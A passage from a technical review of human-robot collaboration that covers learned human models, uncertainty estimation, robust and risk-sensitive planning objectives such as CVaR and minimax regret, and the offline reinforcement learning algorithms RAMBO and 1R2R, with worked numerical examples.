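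The result with the aggressive driver shows why good performance doesn't prove that a model is right. The structured model wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down, so the robot merged in front. Merging was the wrong choice over the planner's five-step horizon but the better one over the full run. A robot with accurate predictions would have waited and done worse. The model's error happened to offset the planner's short horizon, but Swamy and colleagues say that in another environment the two flaws could just as well compound each other. They expect black-box models to perform better in general, given enough of the right data.

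Every human in this study was a computer program, including the eight altered drivers. The experiments show how the learning methods can fail, and the problem that affected the on-policy version could also affect a robot working with real people. The experiments cannot show which model predicts people better, because the researchers chose all the ways the drivers departed from the theory.

### Is a more accurate model more useful?

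In the Overcooked study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online and paired each with one of three kinds of agent. The first kind had trained only with copies of itself, the second with a small population of other agents, and the third with a model trained to imitate human players. Each pair played all five kitchen layouts and scored 20 points for every soup.

Agents trained with the cloned human scored higher in three layouts than both agents trained with copies of themselves and agents trained with a population. In the other two layouts, they scored about as well as the better of those two kinds. Their overall advantage over each kind was statistically significant (p = 0.01 and p < 0.01, respectively). The researchers had left out 41 games in which people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooperating. With those games included, the advantage over agents trained with copies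 of themselves fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The excluded games are relevant to a robot that has to cope with unpredictable people, because players who get in the agent's way are unpredictable too.

The advantage was smaller than in simulation, where the agents' partner was the second cloned model. The cloned model was poor in the two layouts that demanded the most joint strategy, and the agents trained with it did no better there than the best alternative. Still, fitting a model to a few recordings per layout was evidently better than assuming that people play like the agent.

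It is less clear why training with the cloned cook helped. Carroll and colleagues considered whether the cook, being more erratic, might have helped only by exposing the agents to a wider range of situations, whether or not it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because agents trained with a population did not do well either, but they could not rule it out.

Jiang and colleagues' experiments make that explanation more plausible. They trained robot policies with eight models of motorway drivers and tested each policy against versions of all eight fitted to separate recordings. A policy trained with one hand-written formula received an average reward of 26.9 when tested against the same formula. Policies trained with five of the other models, including all three crash-prone networks, did better in that test. Training with drivers that accelerated and steered at random gave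 poor results, so difficult partners seem to help only if their behaviour has some pattern.

The researchers repeated the comparison with handovers, using 1,281 movements by people passing objects to other people. A simulated robot hand had to reach a simulated human hand. The human model that best matched the recordings on an average of six features, including speed and smoothness, produced the worst robot policy of the six models. It was also one of the two models that looked most human to the researchers, and it scored best on the Fréchet distance, a standard measure of how closely generated data resemble real data, in all 14 ways the researchers calculated it.

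So a designer cannot safely choose a human model for training based only on how closely it matches recordings. But Jiang and colleagues tested the policies only against other simulated people, including the crash-prone drivers. A policy that copes well with those drivers may be needlessly careful on a real motorway.

### Recordings with a person in the scene

HABIT (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent dataset for the direct method. It contains 10,563 episodes of 60 tasks, totalling 164 hours, recorded with a two-armed robot and ten human participants. In a third of the tasks the person and the robot do something together, in another third they do separate jobs in the same space, and in the rest the person directs the robot, for example by pointing.

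The researchers found early on that having a person in the scene was not enough to teach the policy how to respond to people. In a waste-sorting task, the operators at first stopped the robot when the person's arm came close, and the trained policy often hit the person. After the researchers told the operators to pull the robot's arms back instead, the policy learned to move out of the way. In another task, the person always pointed at an object immediately after the instruction, and the policy learned to start before the gesture. When the researchers varied the delay from zero to 30 seconds, the policy learned to wait, even when the gesture came four minutes later.

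They then trained two openly available vision-language-action models on six of the tasks, with about 200 episodes for each task, and ran 20 trials per task. The better model, called π0.5, achieved these success rates:

| Task | What the robot has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Table serving | Lift the dishes while the person lays a napkin | 95% |
| Shelf cleaning | Dust each shelf while the person lifts the objects off it | 45% |
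| Waste sorting | Sort cans while the person sorts bottles | 65% |
| Box packaging | Pack one box while the person packs another | 85% |
| Donut serving | Fetch the donut that the person points to | 95% |
| Food storage | Put bread in the container that the person points to | 70% |

For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on recordings of the robot working alone, in the four tasks where this was possible. Recordings with a person helped most in waste sorting and box packaging, where the robot had to keep out of the person's way. They made little difference in donut serving, because the written instruction already specified which donut to fetch.

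The trials with unfamiliar people are the most relevant to human unpredictability. Across the six tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 75.8 percent of trials with a familiar person in familiar clothes, 65.0 percent with clothes in new colours and 64.2 percent with people who were not in the training data. Most of the additional failures happened because the robot handled objects badly. It mostly still yielded and coordinated well, but it misread pointing gestures more often when the person had an unfamiliar build.

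The researchers also put two people side by side in the waste-sorting task, although every training episode had only one. The policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, the same 65 percent as with one person. It avoided a collision in 44 of the 46 cases where someone got in its way, compared with all 43 when there was one person. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same time. Thirteen successes in 20 trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 40 to 85 percent, so the equal scores are little evidence of whether a second person makes the task harder.

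These tests varied people's appearance and number more than their behaviour. The participants followed a written protocol, which in waste sorting even fixed the order in which they picked up the bottles. The training data came from employees who had learned how to do each task. Song and colleagues thus show that a policy can learn to respond to a person's movements and keep much of that ability with a new person, but they did not test it with people who had their own idea of how to do the job.

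### Estimating what the model does not know

If a robot knew where its human model was unreliable, it could be careful there. One way to find out is to train an *ensemble*, a set of models that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) explains that when the models are robot policies, their predictions stay close together in situations like those in the training data and spread out in unfamiliar ones. The spread is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

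Suppose that an ensemble gives an average probability of 50 percent that a person will reach for the left-hand cup. If every model predicts 50 percent, the uncertainty looks like chance. If half the models predict 10 percent and half predict 90, the models disagree about what the data imply, and more data should help. For a choice between two actions, the total variance divides exactly into these two parts:

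p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability from model i and p̄ is the average. In the first case all of the 0.25 is chance, while in the second 0.09 is chance and 0.16 is disagreement.

This calculation treats differences between people as chance. If half the population always reaches left and half always reaches right, and the recordings don't show which group each person belongs to, a model will learn to predict a 50 percent chance of each direction for everyone. Models that sort people into types can avoid this.

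The models in an ensemble also share the gaps in their data. If nobody in the recordings has a certain habit, all the models will probably leave it out, and their predictions may well agree for a person who has it. The same can happen when the robot changes. If Swamy and colleagues had trained ten black-box networks on a person driving alone, all ten would probably have predicted that the person would not react to the robot.

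The other common approach is Bayesian. The designer starts with a probability distribution over possible models and updates it with data to get a *posterior*. *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* (2025) uses this approach to learn how working in parallel affects the time tasks take, so a planner has a range of likely effects instead of a single estimate.

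*A Sensorimotor Reinforcement Learning Framework for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Ghadirzadeh, Bütepage and colleagues, 2016) studied a task in which a person and a robot held the two ends of a plank and rolled a ball to a target position. The researchers used a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that gives each prediction a mean and a variance. After 150 measurements, or roughly one minute, the model predicted the plank's movement and the ball's position well. It predicted the force between the partners less precisely, which the researchers attributed to the unpredictability of human actions.

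The variance in a Gaussian process increases as the robot moves away from the situations in its data. But once the designer has fitted the model's settings, the variance depends only on where the measurements were taken, not on what was measured. If a new partner pushes much harder than the first at a familiar angle of the plank, the predictions will be wrong, but the variance will stay the same until the designer refits the settings.

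Uncertainty estimates for the person's body position have a similar weakness. A network can learn to estimate the noise in its measurements, but according to *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models*, that estimate does not show whether an input is unfamiliar. Some safety systems therefore add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) calculates regions that should contain the person's body with a guaranteed probability. The guarantee applies to conditions like those of the test, in which the person spent 2.3 minutes per hour in the robot's workspace.

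A robot with a good estimate of uncertainty still needs a rule for using it. In their packaging task, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues also trained a classifier to pick the robot's action from the person's movements, and made the robot wait whenever the classifier's uncertainty exceeded a fixed threshold. They estimated the uncertainty from an ensemble, from random changes to the network, and from both together. The best version saved an average of 2.9 seconds per phase. The policy that had learned by trial and error from replayed recordings did not explicitly estimate uncertainty, and it saved 3.4 seconds. Its reward depended on how much time a correct guess would save and how much a wrong one would waste, whereas the fixed threshold did not depend on either.

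## What do robust and risk-sensitive objectives ask for?

Even when a robot knows where its human model may be wrong, how cautious it should be depends on its *objective*, which turns all the returns a policy might earn into a single score. The robot chooses the policy with the best score. Most planners use the average return. Robust and risk-sensitive objectives give bad outcomes more weight, but in different ways, so they can rank policies as differently from one another as from the average.

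An invented example shows how these objectives differ. A robot brings parts to people it has never met and can follow one of three policies. Under Fast, it drives up and stretches out its arm at once. Under Moderate, it approaches slowly and stops short of the person. Under Wait, it stays back until the person comes to fetch the part. Most people are attentive, some are hesitant, and a few are erratic and may step into the path of the arm. The table gives the return for each combination of policy and type of person.

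| Partner | Share of people | Fast | Moderate | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 80% | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Hesitant | 15% | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Erratic | 5% | −40 | −3 | 3 |

### Five ways to score a policy

Each kind of partner corresponds to a human model m. Let p(m) be the share of people whom the model describes, and let V(π, m) be the average return of policy π with them. The *expected return* of the policy is

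Σ p(m) × V(π, m), summed over all models m.

The expected return is 0.8 × 10 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × (−40) = 6.6 for Fast, 6.35 for Moderate and 3 for Wait. A robot that maximises expected return therefore chooses Fast, even though this leads to a serious accident with one partner in twenty.

A *robust objective* ignores the shares. It scores a policy by the worst model in the *uncertainty set* U, which is the collection of models that the designer considers possible:

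min V(π, m), over all models m in U.

If all three kinds of partner are in the set, the worst-case scores are −40 for Fast, −3 for Moderate and 3 for Wait, so the robot waits. Rigter points out that this approach needs no probabilities but can sacrifice performance in nearly every case to do better in a very unlikely one. By waiting instead of choosing Moderate, the robot loses 3 or 4 points with 95 percent of partners and gains 6 with the rest.

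The robust objective guards only against uncertainty about *which* model is true. Within each model it takes an average, so it ignores how much the outcome varies by chance. If Fast always earns 4 points with one partner, and earns 44 or −36 with equal probability with another, the objective gives it the same value in both cases. According to Rigter, this suits tasks that the robot will repeat many times, because good and bad luck then even out.

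*Minimax regret* compares a policy with the best that the robot could have done if it had known the partner. The regret of policy π under model m is

max V(π′, m) − V(π, m), where the maximum is over all policies π′,

and the robot chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The best policy is Fast with an attentive partner, Moderate with a hesitant one and Wait with an erratic one. The largest regret is 43 for Fast (with erratic partners), 7 for Wait (with attentive partners) and 6 for Moderate (with erratic partners), so the robot chooses Moderate. This objective penalises excessive caution as well as recklessness. It also has a strange property. If the designer removes Fast from the list, Moderate becomes the best option with attentive partners, the largest regret of Wait falls from 7 to 4, and the robot now waits. Taking away a policy that the robot was not going to use has made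 it more timid.

The two remaining objectives are risk-sensitive, which means that they use the probabilities but count bad outcomes more heavily. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In the example, the worst 20 percent of outcomes for Fast and for Moderate are exactly those with hesitant and erratic partners. With α = 0.2, Fast scores (0.15 × 4 − 0.05 × 40) / 0.2 = −7, Moderate scores 3.75 and Wait scores 3. An equivalent formula is more useful for computation:

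CVaR = max { η − E[max(η − R, 0)] / α }, where the maximum is over all thresholds η.

R is the return and E is the expected value. The formula takes a threshold and subtracts the average shortfall of returns below it, divided by α. For Moderate, the optimal threshold is 6. Only returns with erratic partners fall below 6, by 9 points, so the average shortfall across all partners is 0.45 and the score is 6 − 0.45 / 0.2 = 3.75, as before.

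*Entropic risk* uses an exponential to magnify bad returns:

−(1/b) ln E[exp(−bR)].

The positive number b sets how strongly the robot avoids risk. With b = 0.1, the attentive partners contribute 0.8 × exp(−1) = 0.29 to the expected value for Fast, while the erratic partners contribute 0.05 × exp(4) = 2.73, although they are one-sixteenth as common. Fast scores −11.4, Moderate about 6.0 and Wait 3.

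| Objective | Fast | Moderate | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 6.6 | 6.35 | 3 | Fast |
| Worst case | −40 | −3 | 3 | Wait |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 43 | 6 | 7 | Moderate |
| CVaR at 20% | −7 | 3.75 | 3 | Moderate |
| Entropic risk, b = 0.1 | −11.4 | 6.0 | 3 | Moderate |

The last two rows depend on a setting the designer must choose. CVaR equals the expected return when α is 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0. In the example, the robot chooses Wait if α is below 15 percent, Moderate if it is between 15 and about 92 percent, and Fast above that. With entropic risk, it chooses Fast if b is below about 0.004 and Wait if b is above about 0.47. So it is hard to predict how a "risk-sensitive" robot will behave without knowing the setting.

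### What a few dozen people can tell the designer

A real designer has to estimate the shares in the table. Suppose the hesitant share stays at 15 percent and a share e of partners is erratic. The expected return is then 9.1 − 50e for Fast and 6.85 − 10e for Moderate, which are equal when e is about 5.6 percent. If two of 40 observed people are erratic, the estimate is 5 percent, which favours Fast. But a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 17 percent. Fast is better by about 2 points at the lower end, and Moderate is better by about 4.5 at the upper end. The designer would need to observe roughly 4,700 people to narrow the margin of error to 0.6 percentage points.

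The designer must also choose the penalty for an accident, and the expected return is sensitive to that too. If Fast earned −46 with an erratic partner instead of −40, Moderate would have the higher average. CVaR at 20 percent favours Moderate unless Fast earns more than 3 points with erratic partners, so under CVaR it hardly matters whether the penalty is 20 points or 200.

The uncertainty set can also account for sampling error. Suppose the set contains every *population* in which between 0.6 and 17 percent of people are erratic, instead of the three kinds of individual. The worst expected return is then about 0.6 for Fast, 5.2 for Moderate and 3 for Wait, so the robust choice is Moderate. The objective is the same as before, but the robot now prepares for the worst plausible mix of people instead of the worst person. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a guarantee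 for such sets. If the procedure that builds the set captures the true model 95 percent of the time, then the robust policy's true expected return will be at least its worst-case score at least 95 percent of the time.

Planning for the worst case is also unreliable when a robot cannot list every possibility and has to sample. A robot that draws 20 imaginary partners from the table has a 36 percent chance of drawing no erratic ones, in which case it will usually choose Moderate. If it draws even one, it will choose Wait, so its caution depends on the chance appearance of a rare partner. *RCSP* (2026), which deals with robots that navigate among moving obstacles, averages the worst fraction of the sampled futures instead of using only the single worst, because one extreme or noisy future would otherwise dominate the score.

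None of the five objectives can protect the robot from a kind of partner the designer left out. A small sample can miss a rare habit. If the designer has seen no erratic partners and counts 85 percent of people as attentive, minimax regret and entropic risk (with b = 0.1) now favour Fast. The worst case and CVaR at 20 percent favour Moderate, but only because Moderate does better with hesitant people.

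### Risk as a worst case

CVaR uses probabilities and the robust objective ignores them, yet the two are closely related. CVaR has a second definition, called its dual form, which Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) use in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. In the three-partner example it reads

CVaR = min Σ q(m) × V(π, m), over all shares q(m) that add up to 1 and are at most p(m) / α.

An imagined adversary changes the mix of partners to lower the robot's expected return, but cannot make any kind of partner more than 1/α times as common as it really is. With α = 0.2, the limit is a factor of five. Against Moderate, the adversary raises the erratic share from 5 to 25 percent and the hesitant share from 15 to 75 percent, leaving no attentive partners. The expected return is then 0.25 × (−3) + 0.75 × 6 = 3.75, the same as the average over the worst fifth of outcomes.

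The same score therefore accounts for both bad luck and a wrong estimate. Moderate will still earn at least 3.75 on average if the designer's estimated shares are wrong, as long as no kind of partner is more than five times as common as estimated. This holds if 17 percent of partners are erratic, but not if some partners are of a kind whose estimated share is zero, because five times zero is still zero.

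Entropic risk has a similar interpretation. The adversary may choose any mix of the partners in the model but incurs a penalty that grows with the distance between the new shares and the original ones. The *entropic value at risk* replaces this penalty with a fixed limit on the distance. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) analyse this measure, among others, in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*.

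In a task with many steps, the adversary can interfere at each one. Chow and colleagues show that the CVaR of the total cost equals the worst expected cost when the adversary's total interference over the run is limited. The adversary multiplies the probability of each transition by some factor, and the product of the factors along any run must not exceed 1/α. This limit stops it from making everything go wrong at once. With α = 0.2, for example, it can make one event five times as likely, or two successive events about 2.2 times as likely each.

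### Tests for a sensible risk measure

There are many other ways to penalise risk, and some lead to absurd choices. To sort them, Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, imagine an agency that certifies robots and requires a deposit large enough to cover each robot's uncertain costs. They propose six axioms, borrowed largely from finance, for setting the deposit.

| Axiom | What it requires |
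|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A plan that costs at least as much in every outcome is at least as risky |
| Translation invariance | A certain extra cost raises the risk by exactly that amount |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the risk |
| Subadditivity | Two activities together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks |
| Comonotone additivity | If two costs always rise and fall together, their risks add up exactly |
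| Law invariance | Only the probabilities of the costs matter, not which events cause them |

The mean, the worst case, CVaR and any weighted average of CVaRs at different levels satisfy all six axioms. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that no other risk measure does.

The mean cost plus the variance, a popular measure, can rank a worse controller above a better one. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four outcomes. The first is never worse and sometimes better, but it scores 3.75 and the second scores 3.44, so a robot that minimises this measure picks the second. The lower cost in the first outcome increases the variance by more than it reduces the mean.

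*Value at risk*, a percentile of the outcomes, violates subadditivity because it does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond the percentile are. In the three-partner example, the 25th percentile of the return is 10 for Fast and 7 for Moderate. A robot that maximises this percentile would choose Fast even if an accident with an erratic partner reduced the return by a million points.

Entropic risk satisfies only monotonicity, translation invariance and law invariance. It is not positively homogeneous, so the robot's choice can depend on the units of the returns. If the designer multiplies every return in the example by five and leaves b at 0.1, the robot switches from Moderate to Wait. With CVaR, the choice stays the same.

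*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) still cites these axioms in support of CVaR. The axioms rule out some bad measures, but they don't determine which level α to use, and in the example the choice of α determines which of the three policies is chosen. Majumdar and Pavone also assume that every cost is measured in money, which is plausible for a damaged car but much less so for a person the robot has frightened.

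Law invariance also needs more thought when a robot can hurt people, because a law-invariant measure does not depend on how the harm is distributed among them. Suppose one robot hurts everyone it works with on one run in twenty, and another hurts one person in twenty on every run. For a single run with a random partner, the probability of harm is one in twenty with either robot, so CVaR gives both the same score. A robust objective over the kinds of partner gives the second robot a much worse score, because it uses the average return for the people who fare worst.

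### A person who changes character at every step

The robust objective is simple to state for three policies and three partners, but in a Markov decision process with many states it usually needs an extra assumption called *rectangularity*. Grand-Clément defines an uncertainty set as rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state or, in a stricter version, one for each pair of state and action. The worst behaviour in one state can then be combined with the worst behaviour in any other.

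The assumption makes the problem tractable, because a planner can work out the worst case one state at a time. In the stricter version, the value v(s) of a state satisfies

v(s) = max over a of min over P of Σ P(s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ × v(s′)],

where P ranges over the possible transition probabilities for that state and action, r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on all large cases.

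People's behaviour in different situations is not independent, but a rectangular uncertainty set treats it as if it were. Suppose a task consists of a handover and then a joint lift. With a slow person, the team loses 5 points at the handover and none at the lift. With a hurried person, it loses none at the handover and 5 at the lift. The smallest rectangular set that contains both people also contains someone who is slow at the handover and hurried at the lift, with whom the team would lose 10 points. If the joint task is worth 8 points and working alone earns 1, the robot would earn 3 by working with either real person. But it works alone, because it plans for the worst case in the set, where working together would earn −2.

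Grand-Clément considers an adversary who can choose a new model from the set at every step, after seeing the current state. For a policy that depends only on the current state, the worst-case return against this adversary is the same as if the set were replaced with its *rectangular extension*, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Planning with a rectangular set therefore means planning for a person who may switch to a different pattern of behaviour at any step, always to the robot's disadvantage.

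Such a person also makes it pointless to learn from experience. One of Grand-Clément's examples can be adapted to handovers. Suppose a person always accepts objects from the same side, but the robot doesn't know which. A robot with no memory can guarantee that the person accepts half of its offers on average, by picking a side at random each time. A robot that remembers the first offer can guarantee that every later one succeeds. If the person may switch sides before each offer, memory doesn't help, and half is again the best guarantee. If the person may switch after seeing which side the robot has chosen, the robot can't guarantee that any offer will succeed.

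Some sets are less extreme. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, which Rigter describes, the behaviour may depart from its usual pattern only a limited number of times. If the limit is one in the lifting task, the robot expects to lose at most 5 points and takes part. Another approach lists several complete human models and makes the adversary pick one for the whole task. This keeps each person consistent, but it rules out the simple calculation above and makes the problem much harder to solve.

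### Caution about the whole task or about each step

A designer who chooses CVaR faces a similar decision. A *static* risk measure applies once, to the total return of a run, while a *dynamic* (or nested) one applies again at each step to the possible outcomes from there on. Rigter illustrates the difference with a two-step process in which each step goes well or badly with equal probability. Of the four equally likely runs, the worst two have penalties of 2 and 4. The static CVaR at 50 percent is their average, 3. The dynamic CVaR is 4, because it assumes the worse half of the possibilities at both steps, which leaves only the worst run.

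The gap grows with the number of steps. Suppose the robot does ten handovers and uses CVaR at 10 percent. For a single handover, Moderate scores 1.5 and Wait scores 3. The table compares two fixed policies over all ten handovers.

| Situation | Always Moderate | Always Wait |
|---|---|---|
| The same person ten times, static CVaR | 15 | 30 |
| Ten strangers, static CVaR | about 48 | 30 |
| Ten strangers, dynamic CVaR | 15 | 30 |

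If all ten handovers are with the same person, they all go well or all go badly, so the risks add up, as comonotone additivity requires. It is very unlikely that more than two or three of ten strangers are erratic, so Moderate is clearly better with them. The dynamic measure still makes the robot wait, because it treats ten strangers as if they were one person.

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that are drawn once and then kept from models that are drawn afresh at each step. Assuming fresh draws when the robot will spend the day with one person is the more dangerous mistake, because the static CVaR of Moderate then looks like 48 when it is really 15, and the robot chooses Moderate as if it were safe. Designers may be tempted to assume fresh draws because this can make the computation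 much easier. Benyamine and colleagues note that maximising the average return over several possible models is NP-hard if the model stays fixed, but efficiently solvable if it changes at every step.

The main argument for dynamic measures is *time consistency*. As Majumdar and Pavone explain it, a plan that will look less risky than another whatever happens at the next step should also look less risky now. Static CVaR can violate this. Suppose a robot will go to one of two workshops with equal probability and uses CVaR at 50 percent. In the first workshop, plan A loses 10 points with probability 0.25 and gains 10 otherwise. In the second, it earns zero. Plan B loses 1 point in both. Once the robot knows its workshop, plan A scores 0 and plan B scores −1 in either one, so the robot prefers A. Before it knows, the worst half of plan A's outcomes consists of the losses of 10 and some of the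 zeros, which average −2.5, so the robot prefers B. A human partner might see this robot start on plan B and then switch to plan A, although nothing unexpected had happened.

Majumdar and Pavone recommend dynamic measures for tasks with many steps because these avoid such reversals, but they admit that the score is harder to interpret. A factory manager can interpret the average over the worst tenth of runs, but not a CVaR of a CVaR of a CVaR. Chow and colleagues credit Osogami with showing that applying a risk measure at every step is equivalent to using a robust objective with a rectangular set. So a designer who does this also assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the person can change for the worse at every step.

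A compromise that keeps the computation simple is hard to find. Benyamine and colleagues studied objectives that average over chance within each model and apply a risk measure to the uncertainty about which model is true. They wanted to keep ordinary dynamic programming, in which the planner works backwards and needs only the current state. Among risk measures that depend only on the probabilities of the returns, and under mild further conditions, they found that only the mean, the worst case and the best case allow this, which rules out CVaR and entropic risk. To use either of those, a designer must add information to the state, apply the measure step by step or give up dynamic programming.

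### A flaw in a popular way to plan with CVaR

Chow and colleagues added information to the state. Their algorithm tracks a risk level that changes during the run and records how much of the adversary's budget is left. They said that the algorithm finds the best policy for static CVaR, and other researchers built on it for several years. Hau and colleagues then showed that it can fail to find that policy, however finely it divides up the risk levels.

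Their counterexample has a single decision. The robot starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, it can either take a certain 0 or gamble, losing 50 points with probability 0.4 and winning 100 otherwise. In the second, it earns 10 whatever it does. The measure is CVaR at 50 percent. If the robot takes the certain 0, the worst half of the outcomes are all 0, so the CVaR is 0; if it gambles, the CVaR is −14. The best score is therefore 0, but the algorithm computes 4.

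The error comes from the order of moves. In the true problem, the robot commits to a policy and the adversary then reweights the outcomes. In the algorithm, the adversary first divides its weight between the two states, and the robot then chooses its action knowing that division. Moving second gives the robot an advantage, so the algorithm computes a score that no real policy can reach. At the division that produces the score of 4, the algorithm rates the gamble and the certain 0 equally, so it might well recommend the gamble.

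The method fails only at finding the best policy. It can still *evaluate* a fixed policy, and the relation between CVaR and a worst case still holds. Hau and colleagues list a 2021 paper by Rigter and co-authors among those affected. That paper became a chapter of Rigter's thesis and extended the method, without proof, to a robot that is uncertain about its environment and learns as it goes. Rigter's proposal about collaboration follows other chapters, on the algorithms RAMBO, which has a robust objective, and 1R2R, which has a risk-sensitive one.

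An older method, by Bäuerle and Ott, avoids the flaw by adding the reward earned so far to the state. The earlier reward matters because only the shortfall below η counts in the threshold formula for CVaR. Whether a loss now will push the total below η depends on what the robot has already earned. A robot that maximises static CVaR may therefore treat the same person in the same situation differently, depending on how much reward it earned earlier in the run.

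With this method, the robot learns slowly because it gets no feedback until the run is over. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) rearranged the formula so that each step has its own reward, equal to the change in the shortfall at that step. They proved that repeated updates converge to the correct values from any bounded starting point, whereas the older method needs a carefully restricted one. For problems where no reward is positive, they also bounded the error from rounding the running total to a grid.

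Adding the running total to the state still makes the problem larger. If the total could take 100 values, the joint repair task of You and colleagues would grow from 2,304 states to 230,400.

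## How is a policy trained against an uncertain human model?

Exact planning works for problems with a few thousand states, but a robot that watches a person's hands and posture faces a continuous range of situations. RAMBO and 1R2R, the two algorithms that Rigter proposed applying to work with people, therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error. They use the *offline* kind, where the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try actions in the real world. This suits collaboration because a half-trained robot does not have to practise on people.

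### Training inside a fitted model

Each recorded step consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In *model-based* offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm first fits a model to these steps, usually by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the model to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. It then trains the policy in simulations that use the model. Both of Rigter's algorithms start each simulated run from a recorded state and stop it after a few steps, before the model's errors can build up. They train on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps, using a standard actor-critic method. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* is a neural network that estimates the return from each state and action.

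Without a safeguard, the policy will exploit the model's errors. Rigter demonstrates this with a toy problem in which an action is a number between −1 and 1 and the reward depends on the state it leads to. The recordings cover only actions between −0.3 and 0.3, and the best of these is 0.3. The fitted model wrongly predicts even better results far outside that range, so a learner without a safeguard chooses an action close to 1.

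Many algorithms guard against this by subtracting a penalty from the reward wherever the models in an ensemble disagree. RAMBO and 1R2R leave the reward unchanged and make the simulated outcomes worse.

### RAMBO: a model that works against the policy

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, use a robust objective, so the policy should do as well as possible in the worst plausible environment:

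max over π of min over P in U of V(π, P).

Here P is a model of the environment and V(π, P) is the expected return of policy π in it. The uncertainty set U contains every model that stays close to the best-fitting model P₀ on the recorded data:

average over the recordings of d(P, P₀)² ≤ ξ.

The distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any event, so it lies between 0 and 1. The average covers only recorded situations, so P can be anything elsewhere. The worst model in the set therefore predicts terrible results for unrecorded actions, and the policy learns to avoid them. As with other robust objectives, the worst-case return is a guaranteed minimum if the set contains the true environment.

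Finding the worst model in such a set is hard, so RAMBO replaces the constraint with a weighted sum. It trains the model to minimise

λ × V(π, P) − average over the recordings of log P(s′ | s, a).

The first term, which is adversarial, rewards the model for lowering the policy's return. The second rewards it for predicting the recordings correctly, and the weight λ sets the balance between the two. When λ is small, the recordings determine the model's predictions wherever there are enough of them, and the adversarial term determines the predictions elsewhere.

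To lower the return, RAMBO uses what Rigter and colleagues call the *model gradient*. For a simulated step from state s to state s′, it is the average of

(r + γ × V(s′) − Q(s, a)) × ∇ log P(s′ | s, a).

Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate of the return before the outcome is known, and r + γ × V(s′) is the estimate afterwards. If the outcome was better than expected, the bracket is positive and the update makes that outcome less likely in future simulations; a worse outcome becomes more likely. Policy-gradient algorithms adjust a policy's action probabilities in the same way, but to raise the return, so RAMBO in effect treats the environment as a second player with the opposite goal.

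The full algorithm is a loop:

1. Fit the model to the recordings by maximum likelihood.
2. Simulate runs of a few steps from recorded states, using the current policy and the current model.
3. Update the policy and the critic on recorded and simulated steps, to raise the return.
4. Update the model to reduce the weighted sum above.
5. Go back to step 2.

In the toy problem, the policy settled on an action of about 0.3 after 15 rounds. The adversarial model still predicted the recorded outcomes accurately but gave low values to actions outside the recorded range.

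### 1R2R: training on the worst of several draws

RAMBO's robust objective guards against uncertainty about the model but not against unlucky chance outcomes. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) presents the second algorithm, which guards against both. It trains an ensemble of models and applies a risk measure, such as CVaR, at every simulated step.

At each step, 1R2R draws several candidate next states from the ensemble and uses the critic to rank them by value. With ten candidates and CVaR at 20 percent, it picks one of the worst two at random. It adds that step to the training data and continues the run from there. The rest is ordinary reinforcement learning, because a critic trained on these pessimistic steps learns the risk-sensitive value.

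Drawing only a few candidates can come close to exact CVaR. Suppose 5 percent of the possible next states are disasters. Exact CVaR at 20 percent would raise their probability to 25 percent. A sample of ten contains no disaster 60 percent of the time, exactly one 32 percent of the time, and more than one 9 percent of the time. Over many steps, disasters therefore make up about 24 percent of simulated outcomes.

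Rigter and colleagues show why this penalises both kinds of uncertainty in a simple case. Suppose each model predicts a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ_A, which represents chance. The centres of the curves also vary between models, with standard deviation σ_E, which represents ignorance. A next state drawn from the whole ensemble then has variance σ_A² + σ_E². If the value rises by one point per unit of the state, CVaR at 10 percent is

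average value − 1.75 × √(σ_A² + σ_E²).

With σ_A = 3 and no disagreement between the models, the penalty is 5.3 points. If the models also disagree with σ_E = 4, it rises to 8.8. More data would bring the penalty back towards 5.3, but not below it, by reducing this disagreement. Swapping the two values also gives 8.8, so the penalty is the same whether more of the uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome or from disagreement between the models.

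*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises methods that conflate the two kinds of uncertainty. Rigter and colleagues combine them deliberately in 1R2R, reasoning that a bad outcome should be avoided whatever its cause, but they also suggest that future work could use measures that weight the two separately.

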